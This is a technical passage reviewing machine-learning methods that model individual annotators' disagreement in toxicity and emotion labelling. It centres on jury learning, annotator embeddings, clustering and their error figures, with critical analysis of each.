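### Six emotions and some very short columns

On GoEmotions, the team ran a separate yes-or-no task for each of six emotions and compared the multi-task network with the baseline on majority labels only. The multi-task network did better on joy (49.5 against 47.8) and sadness (50.4 against 49.2) but worse on anger, disgust, surprise and fear, with the largest gap on fear (55.0 against 59.0). Results varied so much between runs that the two systems' ranges largely overlap.

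The results were probably weaker because many annotators had labeled too few examples. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data and six had fewer than 100. Annotators also chose each emotion rarely, from 1.6% of the time for fear to 4.0% for joy. At that rate, someone with 100 labels would have marked fear once or twice, and some heads had no positive examples.

When the team kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task network led on four emotions, but by less than one point on each. Excluding the other annotators makes the test of the design fairer, but it also removes a third of the people whose views the method was meant to preserve.

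Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest a related fix, using only the best-performing heads for the final prediction. They also warn against weighting heads just to predict the majority label better, because this might exclude the annotators who disagree with the majority most, which could marginalize them more than ordinary voting does. Their fix is therefore safe only if "best-performing" means that a head predicts its own annotator well.

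### Spread as a measure of uncertainty

A multi-annotator model also gives a direct estimate of how much people would disagree. If it predicts that $n_1$ annotators would call a post hateful and $n_0$ would not, the spread is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n_1 n_0}{(n_1 + n_0)^2}$$

which is 0 when the predictions are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly.

On the Gab corpus, the spread of the network's outputs tracked real disagreement between annotators better than two standard measures of uncertainty. One is the probability that an ordinary classifier assigns to its own answer. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. The spread also did better on the emotions, apart from joy in the full dataset. The correlation on Gab was only moderate, at roughly 0.47, but three raters can only agree or split two to one,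 so the measure of real disagreement is itself crude.

The spread was also wider when the multi-task network was wrong. It averaged 0.049 for correct predictions, about what a split of 17 to 1 would give, and 0.170 for incorrect ones, about a split of 14 to 4. Among "not hateful" predictions, it averaged 0.040 for correct ones and 0.141 for those that missed a hateful post. The team therefore propose sending posts with a wide spread to human moderators, or treating a "not hateful" prediction with a wide spread as "hateful". They say that such a prediction is very likely to be wrong, but this doesn't follow from the averages alone. Correct "not hateful" predictions outnumber missed posts by more than twenty to one on this corpus, so many of those with a wide spread could still be correct.

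The spread is a poor way to detect objections from small groups. If two of the 18 annotators belonged to the target group and only those two objected to a post, the spread would be 0.099, well below the average for missed posts. A moderation queue sorted by widest spread would put posts that divided the annotators more evenly first. The model does keep the two objections under their annotators' numbers, so a developer who knew which annotators belonged to the group could look for those objections directly.

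More recent evidence casts doubt on inferring disagreement from predicted answers. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when people would disagree about which values, such as achievement or personal security, underlie an argument. They used four annotators' labels for eight values. Random guessing had an F1 score of 0.51 at spotting disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1. A shared model with one head per annotator scored 0.25, and separate models for each annotator scored 0.36. A BERT classifier trained directly on examples of agreement and disagreement scored 0.70, and a larger language model trained the same way scored 0.80.

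The comparison somewhat favours the direct classifiers, because the team balanced the classifiers' training data with paraphrased examples and could not do the same for the annotator models. On Gab, a model trained directly on disagreement had done no better than the multi-annotator designs. Still, the below-chance result shows that the spread may not work on a new dataset, so it needs to be tested there first. Direct classifiers also have a drawback, since they predict whether people will disagree but not who will object.

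### Annotator embeddings

With thousands of annotators, a separate head for each one becomes hard to train. A head that turns 768 numbers into two scores has 1,538 adjustable values, and in the Kumar dataset, training would have to set them from one annotator's few dozen ratings.

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, replaced the heads with annotator embeddings, learned lists of numbers that each represent one person's habits of judgment. Their model, AART, adds the embedding $f(a_j)$ of annotator $j$ to the list of numbers $e(x_i)$ that represents the text, and passes the sum to a final layer that all annotators share. Training minimizes

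$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f(a_j) \rVert_2 + \alpha \sum_{j,j'} \mathcal{L}_C(j,j')$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ penalizes wrong predictions of individual labels. The $\lambda$ term pulls every embedding towards zero, so the model treats people much alike until it has enough ratings to distinguish them. The $\alpha$ term moves the embeddings of people who rated the same text closer together if they gave it the same label and further apart if they did not.

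An embedding here is as long as the text representation, so each annotator still has 768 adjustable values. The saving comes mostly from the shared layer and the pull towards zero. The design may also be quite restrictive. If the final layer is a single linear one with weights $W$, then

$$W\big(e(x_i) + f(a_j)\big) = W e(x_i) + W f(a_j)$$

and the annotator's part, $W f(a_j)$, is the same for every text. For yes-or-no labels, it only makes the person stricter or more lenient across the board. It cannot represent someone who is stricter than average about homophobia and more lenient about angry replies to it, which is the kind of difference that Goyal and colleagues found between their pools of raters.

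Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with the multi-task network and a majority-label classifier on three datasets, and scored all of them against individual labels. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible label. One score pools all ratings, so prolific annotators dominate it. The other is calculated for each annotator and then averaged, so that everyone counts equally. On offensive tweets with 819 annotators, the results were:

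| Model | Macro F1, ratings pooled | Macro F1, averaged over annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label classifier | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| Multi-task network | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| AART | 77.4 | 69.7 |

This supplies the comparison missing from the Gab results. When each annotator counts equally, the multi-task network, with its separate head for each annotator, was less accurate than giving everyone the majority's predicted answer. The same was true, by smaller margins, on an irony dataset with 74 annotators and a set of tweets about toxicity with 334. AART did best on this measure on all three datasets, although its lead on irony was only about one point.

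The team also looked at the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority. On the offensive tweets, the majority-label classifier was 14 percentage points less accurate for them than for everyone else, compared with 7 points for both the multi-task network and AART. On the toxicity tweets, the gap fell from 20 points to about 4 or 5. This is good evidence that learning from individual labels helps dissenters relative to others, although the gap can also narrow because predictions for the others get worse. The team acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish a principled dissenter from an unreliable annotator.

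They measured disagreement on an item using only the predictions for annotators who had rated it, which avoids comparing eighteen predicted votes with three real ones. On the offensive tweets, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.33 for the multi-task network and up to 0.39 for AART. On irony, the multi-task network did slightly better than AART.

Xu and Jurgens describe a newer variant that stores no embeddings. Instead, a second network generates a small set of adjustments to the language model for each annotator. Other designs assign outputs to groups instead of individual annotators. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) combine a head for the annotator's group with a head for the target group, so ten groups of each kind need 20 heads instead of 100, one for each pairing.

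### Clustering annotators by agreement

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had suggested grouping similar annotators and giving each group a head. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested this idea on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, with 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. Their procedure needs no demographic data:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the items that both labelled and calculate how well they agree, using Cohen's kappa or, where an item can have several labels, the overlap between the two sets of labels.
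2. Subtract the agreement from 1 to get a distance.
3. Use k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to put annotators who are close together into clusters. The number of clusters is the smallest number of annotators on any item, usually three.
4. Take a majority vote inside each cluster, so that it has one label for each item that its members rated.
5. Train one of the three designs with clusters in place of annotators, and take a majority vote over the clusters' predictions.

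Eleven people labelled the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, and the procedure sorted them into clusters of three, three and five. One cluster had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training posts, even though clustering is meant to give each output enough data.

In most of the 40 datasets, the same few people had labelled everything, so each annotator counted as a separate cluster. The method grouped annotators in only 15 datasets. The multi-task network with clusters scored higher than the one with individual annotators on 11 of these, and higher than the majority-label baseline on all 15. On Nigerian Pidgin, macro F1 was 23.5 for the baseline, 25.1 with individual annotators and 62.5 with clusters.

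Some of the baselines appear to have failed to train, which makes the gains look larger than they are. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of posts are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have an F1 of 79.5 on that label and 0 on the other two, for an average of 26.5, the same as the baseline's score. The baselines for Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech score within a fraction of a point of a constant answer. The Yoruba sentiment baseline is 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another, and the lower figure matches the score of a constant answer.

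The English hate speech data is the Gab corpus, where a majority-label classifier can clearly do better. The baseline in *Dealing with Disagreements* had an F1 of 57.3 on hateful posts, which works out to a macro F1 of about 76. The best clustered model scored 73.6, although the two teams used different language models and test splits. On the 11 datasets without a suspicious baseline, the clustered multi-task network's lead ranged from 0.3 to 12.2 points.

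Even the genuine gains do not show that minority judgments are preserved, because Belay and colleagues scored every system against majority labels. A dissenter can be outvoted within a cluster, and a cluster of dissenters can be outvoted two to one in the final vote. The clustered model's score rises when it overrules dissenters as the original majority did. To test whether minority judgments are preserved, a study would need to compare each cluster's predictions with its own members' labels.

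The method also depends on annotators having rated the same items. In the Kumar dataset, most pairs of annotators have no comment in common, so their agreement can't be measured. Belay and colleagues leave this case to future work. They also propose scoring against soft labels, which would at least count the dissenting ratings.

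## Jury learning: how the system reaches a verdict

Gordon and colleagues built jury learning on the Kumar dataset, where clustering by agreement fails. Their model connects annotators through their recorded attributes and the wording of the comments they rated, so it can learn about one person from another even if the two never rated the same comment. The system also drops the final vote over all annotators. Instead, the person running it, called the practitioner in the paper, decides what kinds of people sit on the jury and how many seats each kind gets.

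### From a comment to a decision

A platform that wants a decision on a new comment goes through five steps:

1. The practitioner fills twelve seats. A seat can ask for one attribute, such as "conservative", or for a combination, such as a Black LGBTQ+ woman. It can also name one particular annotator.
2. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment, from 0 to 4.
3. For each seat, the system picks a matching annotator at random. It then averages the twelve predicted ratings.
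4. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries with the same composition but different members.
5. It reports the median of the 100 averages. If this is above 1, the scale's point for "slightly toxic", the verdict is "toxic".

The default of twelve jurors comes from American courts, but a jury can be any size if the dataset contains enough matching people. For tasks with categories rather than scores, each jury takes a majority vote instead of averaging.

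The practitioner can also see how the 100 juries' results were spread and open any one jury. For each juror, the interface shows the predicted rating, the person's recorded background and past ratings, and the model's usual error for that person. It also shows where the juror falls among all annotators in the same group, as a reminder that another member might have voted differently.

Unlike a majority vote, an average takes account of how strongly people object, so it changes some results even if nobody reserves a seat. The ratings 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4 from the earlier example produce a majority for "not toxic", but their average is 1.4, which is above the threshold. In a jury of twelve, four people who would rate a comment 4 are enough for a "toxic" verdict, even if the other eight would rate it 0. The threshold is also lower than the median of 2 that Kumar and colleagues required.

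### Why the design resembles a film recommender

A developer with a crowdsourced dataset is in much the same position as a film service such as Netflix, which has thousands of viewers who have each rated a few films and wants to predict the missing ratings. In both cases, people's opinions depend partly on groups they belong to and partly on personal taste that no survey records.

TensorFlow's *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)*, a tutorial for the software library that Gordon and colleagues used, builds a small film recommender of this kind. It represents each film, user and user attribute, such as gender or occupation, by a list of 32 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the known ratings, so a film's numbers come from the ratings viewers have already given it.

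A recommender system has no useful numbers for a film that nobody has rated, which engineers call the cold start problem. In film recommendation, the problem arises mainly with new releases, but in moderation it arises with every comment, because the annotators never saw the comments the system has to judge. Gordon and colleagues therefore replaced the learned numbers with the output of BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. BERTweet computes this output from the words alone and gives similar output for comments with similar content, so the jury learning model can use what each annotator thought of similar earlier comments.

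The model has no learned numbers specific to someone who has rated nothing, so it could only guess that person's ratings from the groups they belong to. The jurors all come from the dataset's annotators.

For each prediction, the system joins three kinds of embeddings into one long list:

$$x_0 = [\,e_{\text{text}};\; e_{\text{annotator}};\; e_{\text{groups}}\,]$$

The group embeddings cover gender, race, education, political affiliation, age, whether the person is a parent, and whether religion is important to them. Every woman's ratings help to train the embedding for women, so the model can make a reasonable guess about a woman who rated only twenty comments. Her own embedding then captures how she differs from what her groups predict. It has 32 adjustable values, compared with 1,538 for a separate head in the multi-annotator network. Even so, most annotators gave fewer than 32 ratings,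 so the model depends heavily on other people's ratings.

### How the network combines the text and the person

The joined list goes into a Deep and Cross Network, a design that *DCN V2* (2020) developed for large recommender systems. Its cross layers multiply the input numbers with one another:

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the list that enters layer $l$, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The last term is $x_l$ itself, so each layer only adds to the list it receives.

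The multiplication lets the model represent an annotator who reacts differently to different subjects. Suppose one number, $t$, is 1 for comments that mock gay people and 0 for all others, and another, $a$, describes an annotator. If the model only adds them, $a$ shifts the person's predicted rating of every comment equally, which was probably AART's limitation. The product $a \times t$ is 0 unless the comment mocks gay people, so it can make the person's predicted ratings stricter for those comments only.

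A single cross layer can multiply two inputs, and each further layer adds one more. Jury learning has three cross layers, so it can multiply up to four inputs. It can therefore combine gender, race and a feature of the text to represent a view that is common among Black women but not among Black people or women in general. Alongside the cross layers, a "deep" network of three ordinary layers learns patterns that aren't simple products. A final layer turns the results into one predicted rating.

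An ordinary deep network could in principle learn the products too, but inefficiently. TensorFlow's demonstration uses artificial data in which the chance that a customer clicks on an advertisement for a blender depends mostly on whether they have bought both bananas and cookbooks. A model with one cross layer and 16 adjustable values predicted this chance almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.0001, while a deep network with 166,401 values had an error of 0.093. The cross layer was bound to do well, because the data was generated using such products. On real film ratings, the average error was 0.933 with a cross layer and 0.935 without, a difference within the variation between runs.

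The cross layers may therefore matter less to jury learning than the embeddings do. Gordon and colleagues don't report a version without them, so their results can't show whether this is true. Škrlj, Mramor and colleagues (2025), in *DCN^2*, describe the design as a robust baseline in working recommender systems, although their revised version did better in live tests.

A more specific criticism is that all annotators share one network. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* that such a network may fit the dominant groups and fail to learn distinct patterns for smaller ones. Their alternative has several small "expert" networks and a gate that picks two or three for each prediction, based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. They compared it with their own rebuild of jury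 learning, which used a newer language model. The rebuild was often among the second-best systems on the five datasets but did much worse on the Kumar data, where the expert design had the lowest error in every demographic group.

This weakness is surprising because Gordon and colleagues designed the system for the Kumar dataset. The makeup of the test data may partly explain it. Only 40% of the Kumar annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other four datasets, and an annotator embedding doesn't help with someone who was absent from training. A platform that runs jury learning avoids this problem because its jurors are the people whose ratings trained the model.

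### Two stages of training

BERTweet is already trained on tweets, while the annotator embeddings, group embeddings and Deep and Cross Network start from random numbers. If the developer trains them all together for too long, BERTweet overfits, meaning it memorizes the training comments and gets worse on new ones. If the developer stops early enough to prevent this, the other parts are still undertrained.

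Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet to recognize toxic language, using a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw. They then trained the complete system on the Kumar ratings in two stages. They trained all the parts together for two epochs, or passes through the data, then froze BERTweet and trained only the other parts for eight more. Further passes brought no noticeable improvement. The whole procedure ran on one graphics card, with most of the recommender part in the computer's ordinary memory.

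Each training example is one person's rating of one comment. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, so a two-point miss is penalized four times as much as a one-point miss. Predicting an average minimizes the expected penalty, so when the model has little information about someone, it will tend to predict a moderate rating close to what similar people would give. It might predict 2.5 for an annotator who would rate the comment 4. This mostly affects people whose views are unusual for their groups, including some of the dissenters the system is supposed to keep.

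### What the median jury protects against

Taking the median of several averages is an established statistical method called median of means. In the usual version, which de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, analyse, a statistician divides a sample into separate blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. In jury learning, the blocks are juries:

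$$\text{verdict score} = \text{median}(\bar r_1, \dots, \bar r_{100}), \qquad \bar r_b = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \in J_b} \hat r_j(x)$$

where $J_b$ is the $b$-th jury and $\hat r_j(x)$ is the model's predicted rating of comment $x$ by juror $j$.

The median jury is meant to stop a few bad predictions from deciding the verdict. Suppose the eligible annotators would rate a comment 0.9 on average, and the model predicts most of their ratings correctly but wrongly predicts 4 for a few. The table compares a simple average over all the annotators with the median jury.

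| Share of annotators with a wrong prediction | Average over everyone | Juries with no wrong prediction | Median jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | 89% | 0.90 |
| 4% | 1.02 | 61% | 0.90 |
| 6% | 1.09 | 48% | 1.16 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 28% | 1.16 |

When the predictions for 4% of annotators are wrong, the simple average wrongly labels the comment toxic, but the median jury gets it right because most juries include none of those annotators. At 6%, most juries include at least one, and the median jury gets it wrong too. For a jury of twelve, the change comes at about 5.6%, where $(1-\varepsilon)^{12}$ falls below one half.

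Statistical theory has a similar condition. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) advises using more than twice as many blocks as there are bad observations, so that clean blocks are sure to be in the majority. With separate blocks of twelve, this allows fewer than one bad observation in 24, or about 4%. The paper also proves that the method can cope with up to half the data being bad, but only if the blocks are small enough. A practitioner has little freedom to shrink the blocks, because smaller juries have fewer seats to distribute among the groups. A jury of three would tolerate wrong predictions for about 20% of annotators, but it would have only three seats.

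Gordon and colleagues don't say whether one annotator may sit on several of the 100 juries. If that were forbidden, filling six seats on each jury with non-binary jurors would require 600 people, and the dataset has only about 170, so overlapping juries are the more plausible reading. Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail (2019), in *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means*, prove that random, overlapping blocks keep almost the same accuracy guarantees as separate ones. The error shrinks as the number of observations grows, and any number of blocks is allowed. Drawing 1,000 juries instead of 100 would make the reported median more stable, but the 170 or so non-binary annotators would still supply only one prediction each.

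The method does not protect against errors that jurors share. If the model puts every woman's rating 0.3 too low and women hold six seats, every jury's average is 0.15 too low, and so is the median. The practitioner would get no warning, because the 100 juries would agree as closely as before. Every juror's predicted rating depends on BERTweet's encoding of the comment, so if BERTweet encodes a reclaimed slur as an attack, the error can affect the whole jury. A badly learned group embedding affects the predictions for everyone in the group. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the median is less effective against systematic errors.

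Taking the median also doesn't distinguish a wrong prediction from a rare opinion. In the example with 4%, even if the predicted 4s were correct, they would not affect the median jury's verdict, just as they would not affect a majority vote. A practitioner who wants a small group's view to count has to reserve seats for that group, and one seat may not be enough. If eleven jurors would rate a comment 0.7 and one would rate it 4, the average is 0.98, and the comment passes. If two jurors would rate it 4, the average is 1.25.

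### How the verdict differs from a soft label

Like a soft label, jury learning can report a percentage, such as 85% of juries finding the comment toxic. But this is a share of juries, and juries agree with each other more than individual people do. Suppose the eligible jurors' predicted ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1. About 62% of them would rate the comment above 1, but about 85% of juries of twelve would have an average above 1. With the same individual ratings but juries of 48, the figure would be 98%.

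The 85% therefore measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors happen to be drawn. It doesn't measure how many people object, and it isn't the probability that the verdict is right, because the calculation treats every predicted rating as correct.

A soft label doesn't record who disagrees, so a practitioner can do little with it except side with the larger group. A platform for LGBTQ+ people, for example, may want LGBTQ+ annotators to count for more than their 16% share of the annotator pool. With soft labels, it would have to collect new ratings from a different crowd, whereas jury learning lets it change who sits on the jury and recompute the verdict from the same model. One dataset can therefore serve several communities.

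A developer could get part of this advantage without modelling individuals, since predicting a separate soft label for each group and weighting each group by its number of jury seats would give nearly the same average. Individual predictions show the spread within each group, and they let the developer choose jurors by combinations of attributes or by name. They also avoid presenting a group as if it had a single opinion. Gordon and colleagues wanted to prevent this, but they concede that the final verdict brings some of the problem back because it reduces 100 different juries to one answer.

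### Juries whose seats change with the topic

A community may want different jurors for different comments. In one of the paper's scenarios, the founder of a news-sharing site and her users agree that four of the twelve jury seats should depend on a comment's section. Those seats go to women for comments in the women's rights section, and to members of other groups for comments in other sections. Gordon and colleagues call this a conditional jury and compare it to peer review, in which a conference picks different reviewers for each paper.

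Changing the jury to suit the comment requires no retraining, because the model has already predicted everyone's rating. A short rule fills the reserved seats based on the comment. In the example code, six jurors are the same for every tweet. The other six are women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and Black people if it contains "#blm". Gordon and colleagues suggest that software that sorts texts by topic could replace the keywords.

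Such a rule contains decisions that are easy to overlook. The sample code checks for "#metoo" first and stops if it finds it, so a tweet with both hashtags gets six extra women and no seats for Black jurors, even if it attacks a Black woman. A racist tweet with neither hashtag doesn't trigger the rule. Topic-sorting software would catch more of these cases but would also make mistakes. A comment sent to the wrong jury could get the wrong verdict even if the model predicted every juror's judgment perfectly.

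The practitioner also has to write the rule by hand, because the model has no separate input for the group that a comment targets. Gupta and colleagues criticize jury learning for this. They are right about the inputs, but the cross layers can learn some of the relationship between annotator and target from the text, for instance that women rate comments about women more strictly. Gupta and colleagues' own model makes this relationship explicit by taking the target group as an input and predicting a judgment for each annotator group. The developer can then combine these judgments with weights $\pi(a,t)$, where $a$ is the annotators' group and $t$ is the target group. Giving women a weight of one half when $t$ is women has much the same effect as reserving six jury seats for them.

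This version needs only annotators' group membership, so a developer doesn't have to track individuals. But someone or something must identify the target of every comment, and that can go wrong just as a keyword rule can. Without individual predictions, the developer also can't seat a particular person or inspect how one juror voted.

### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

If a jury finds a comment harmless, the person it offended may want to know what kind of jury would have decided otherwise. Jury learning answers by searching for a counterfactual jury, the composition closest to the current one that gives the opposite verdict. Let $p_k$ be the number of seats that group $k$ has now, $p_k^*$ the number it would have after the change, and $s_k$ the group's predicted rating. To turn "not toxic" into "toxic", the system solves

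$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad p_k^* \ge 0, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1$$

where each $p_k^*$ is a whole number. The same search works for individual annotators in place of groups.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.4 for group A, which has four seats, and 0.7 for group B, which has eight. The jury's average is $(4 \times 1.4 + 8 \times 0.7)/12 = 0.93$, so the comment passes. Each seat that moves from B to A adds $0.7/12$, or about 0.06, to the average. The last column assumes that ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

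| Seats for A | Seats for B | Average | Sum of squared changes | Juries with an average above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.93 | 0 | 41% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.99 | 2 | 49% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.05 | 8 | 57% |

Changing the verdict to "toxic" requires reassigning two seats. The share of juries that reach that verdict rises only from 41% to 57%, so a practitioner who saw only the verdict would overestimate how different the two jury compositions are.

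The search is harder than the convex optimization problem Gordon and colleagues describe, because seats must be whole numbers and standard convex methods allow fractions. In this example, those methods would move just over 1.14 seats, which rounds to one, and moving one seat leaves the verdict unchanged. The system therefore needs to use a solver that handles whole numbers or check the rounded answer.

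Squaring the changes also affects which jury counts as closest, because it favors changes spread across more groups. Suppose the eight seats outside group A belonged to two groups of four, both with a predicted rating of 0.7. Giving group A two seats from one of them would make the sum of squared changes $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. Taking one seat from each would make it $2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 6$, so the system would choose that jury. It can even choose a jury with more new members, because moving one seat from each of three groups to three other groups also gives a sum of 6, less than the 8 for moving two seats from one group to another.

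Some comments have no counterfactual jury. If the model predicts a rating below 1 for every group, no division of seats can produce "toxic". Knowing this would help a user who appeals a decision, because a different mix of groups would not have changed the verdict. It wouldn't prove that nobody objects, since the model may still predict ratings far above 1 for individuals within the groups.

### How far the comparison with a legal jury goes

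Gordon and colleagues took two ideas from American juries, that a group of voters should replace a single decision-maker and that someone should select the group, but they left out deliberation. Legal jurors hear the same case and discuss it, so one can point out something the others missed. In jury learning, the jurors never meet or see the comment. The system predicts twelve ratings separately and averages them. If one annotator would recognize a coded insult, the model may predict a high rating for that person, but this doesn't change the other eleven predictions.

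This loss could be serious for minority views, because a single informed juror can persuade a real jury but has only one twelfth of the weight in a simulated one. But deliberation also has risks, and Gordon and colleagues mention group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group towards a more extreme position than its members first held. A simulated jury avoids this, as well as any pressure on jurors to agree with the loudest member.

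Jury selection also differs from that in an American court, where the parties argue over who may serve. The jury learning interface lets one practitioner fill every seat. The software would allow a negotiated choice, as in the news-site scenario, but doesn't require one.

The jury metaphor also leaves open why the jurors' opinions should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which studies how developers use human ratings to train chatbots, distinguishes between treating ratings as evidence about the right answer and giving annotators the authority to decide it. It places jury learning under authority, since the practitioner chooses whose views determine the result. This fits Gordon and colleagues' statement that no classifier can satisfy everyone and that "we have to make a choice", but some of their examples treat jurors' opinions as evidence. They want LGBTQ+ jurors for transphobic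 comments partly because these jurors may be better informed, and they would choose doctors for a medical jury because of their training.

The two justifications can call for different juries. If jurors' judgments serve as evidence, the practitioner should pick the people who judge most accurately, and can reasonably use the median to discount a rare prediction that is probably a mistake. If jurors have a right to decide because the comment affects them, inaccuracy is no reason to exclude anyone, and using the median can deny a small group its say by discounting objections that the model predicted correctly.

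## Jury learning tested: prediction error and the juries moderators chose

A jury's verdict depends on how accurately the model predicts what its members would say. Gordon and colleagues tested these predictions on 5,000 comments from the Kumar dataset that they had kept out of training. The comments had 24,545 ratings from 11,262 annotators. The team measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the dataset's scale from 0 to 4.

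The test used comments that were new to the model, rated by annotators whose other ratings were in its training data. Annotators had about two ratings each in the test and at least twenty overall, so most of their ratings were available for training.

### Predicting one person's rating

The ordinary classifier, BERTweet trained on merged ratings, predicts the same rating of a comment for every annotator. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.90. A version of jury learning given an annotator's groups but not their identity reached 0.81, and the full model reached 0.61. For comparison, Xu and colleagues found that always predicting the dataset's average rating gives an error of about 1.05, though not on the same test comments.

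Adding group information reduced the prediction error by 0.09, and adding each annotator's identity reduced it by another 0.20. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from personal habits of judgment, although the team didn't test individual information without group information.

| Annotators | Number in the test | MAE, ordinary classifier | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
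| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 6,077 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 6,985 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

(Men and women add up to more than the total, so some annotators apparently appear in both rows.)

The ordinary classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators than for any other group in the table. Jury learning improved accuracy most for them, and the gap between the racial groups with the most and least accurate predictions fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

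An MAE doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. If the errors for Black annotators went in both directions equally often, they would largely cancel out in a jury, but if the predictions were mostly too low, Black jurors would add less to the verdict than they should. The training method makes underestimates likely for people who object unusually strongly.

Some of the remaining error probably comes from annotators' own mistakes. Gordon's doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (2023), presents jury learning and the Disagreement Deconvolution as parts of one pipeline, but the accuracy tests used raw ratings, without the deconvolution's correction for such mistakes.

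The evidence for small groups is thin. Gordon and colleagues tested only two combinations of three attributes, and one of them, conservative Hispanic men, had 54 annotators. With two test ratings per annotator, the margin of error on that group's MAE would be at least ±0.08, as large as the gap between racial groups. They also report no separate figure for non-binary annotators, the group whose share the moderators increased the most.

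### Predicting the average of ten people

A platform acts on the jury's average, so the team also tested how well the model predicted that average. No comment had twelve ratings, but 550 had ten, so the team treated each set of ten annotators as a jury and compared the average of their real ratings with the average of the model's predictions for them. The MAE was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

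The comparison favours jury learning, because the model knew who sat on each panel and the classifier did not. By Xu and colleagues' figures, ratings of the same comment have an average standard deviation of 0.73, so the average of ten randomly chosen people would typically be about 0.18 away from the average of the whole pool. A classifier that predicted the pool's average perfectly would still be off by that much. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) saw a similar gain on the same dataset in *When the Majority is Wrong* and called it "unsurprising" for this reason. A harder test would compare the full model with the version that knew only each panel's demographics, but Gordon's team gives no panel-level result for that version.

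The system is designed to make predictions for a known panel, so the advantage isn't a flaw in jury learning itself. But it limits what we can conclude from the result about accuracy on the traditional task of predicting a merged label, because a live platform doesn't have ten real annotators whose identities would help predict a new comment's label.

If the ten jurors' errors were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging them would reduce the individual MAE of 0.61 to about 0.19. The panel's actual MAE was 0.27, which suggests that jurors' errors on the same comment are slightly correlated, at roughly 0.1. With that correlation, the error would not fall below about 0.2 however many jurors a practitioner added.

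An error of this size can change the verdict when the jury average is near the threshold of 1. If the model predicts an average of 1.2, the comment is judged toxic, but with a typical error of 0.27, the real average would be below 1 about 28% of the time. The team doesn't report how often the predicted and real verdicts differed.

The panels were also groups that happened to exist in the data rather than designed juries. If their comments came in the survey's usual batches of twenty, the 550 juries would include only about 28 different sets of people.

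### Have other teams matched the result?

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) later matched the MAE of 0.61 on the Kumar data with a different design, in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*. They wrote a text description of each annotator, covering demographics, earlier ratings and answers to survey questions such as whether toxic content is a problem. They used an OpenAI text embedding model to turn this description and the comment into numbers, then trained a small network to predict the rating. Its MAE was 0.61 with all the information and 0.75 with the comment alone.

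Even without information about the annotator, the newer model made far smaller errors than Gordon's classifier, which had an MAE of 0.90. Adding personal information then reduced the newer model's error by 0.14, compared with the original improvement of 0.29. The newer language model may explain part of the difference. The choice of target could also matter, because a classifier trained to predict averages is at a disadvantage when scored by MAE. For the ratings 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, predicting the average of 1.4 gives an MAE of 1.68, while predicting 0 gives 1.4.

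Jaggi and colleagues also built a recommender closer to jury learning, with a learned embedding for each annotator. It barely reduced the error, from 0.81 for their baseline to about 0.80. Fleisig and colleagues did no better when they added annotator numbers to a language model, with an error of 0.80. Neither design had the cross layers that let jury learning multiply features of the person by features of the text. These layers may therefore matter more than film ratings suggested, but the designs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

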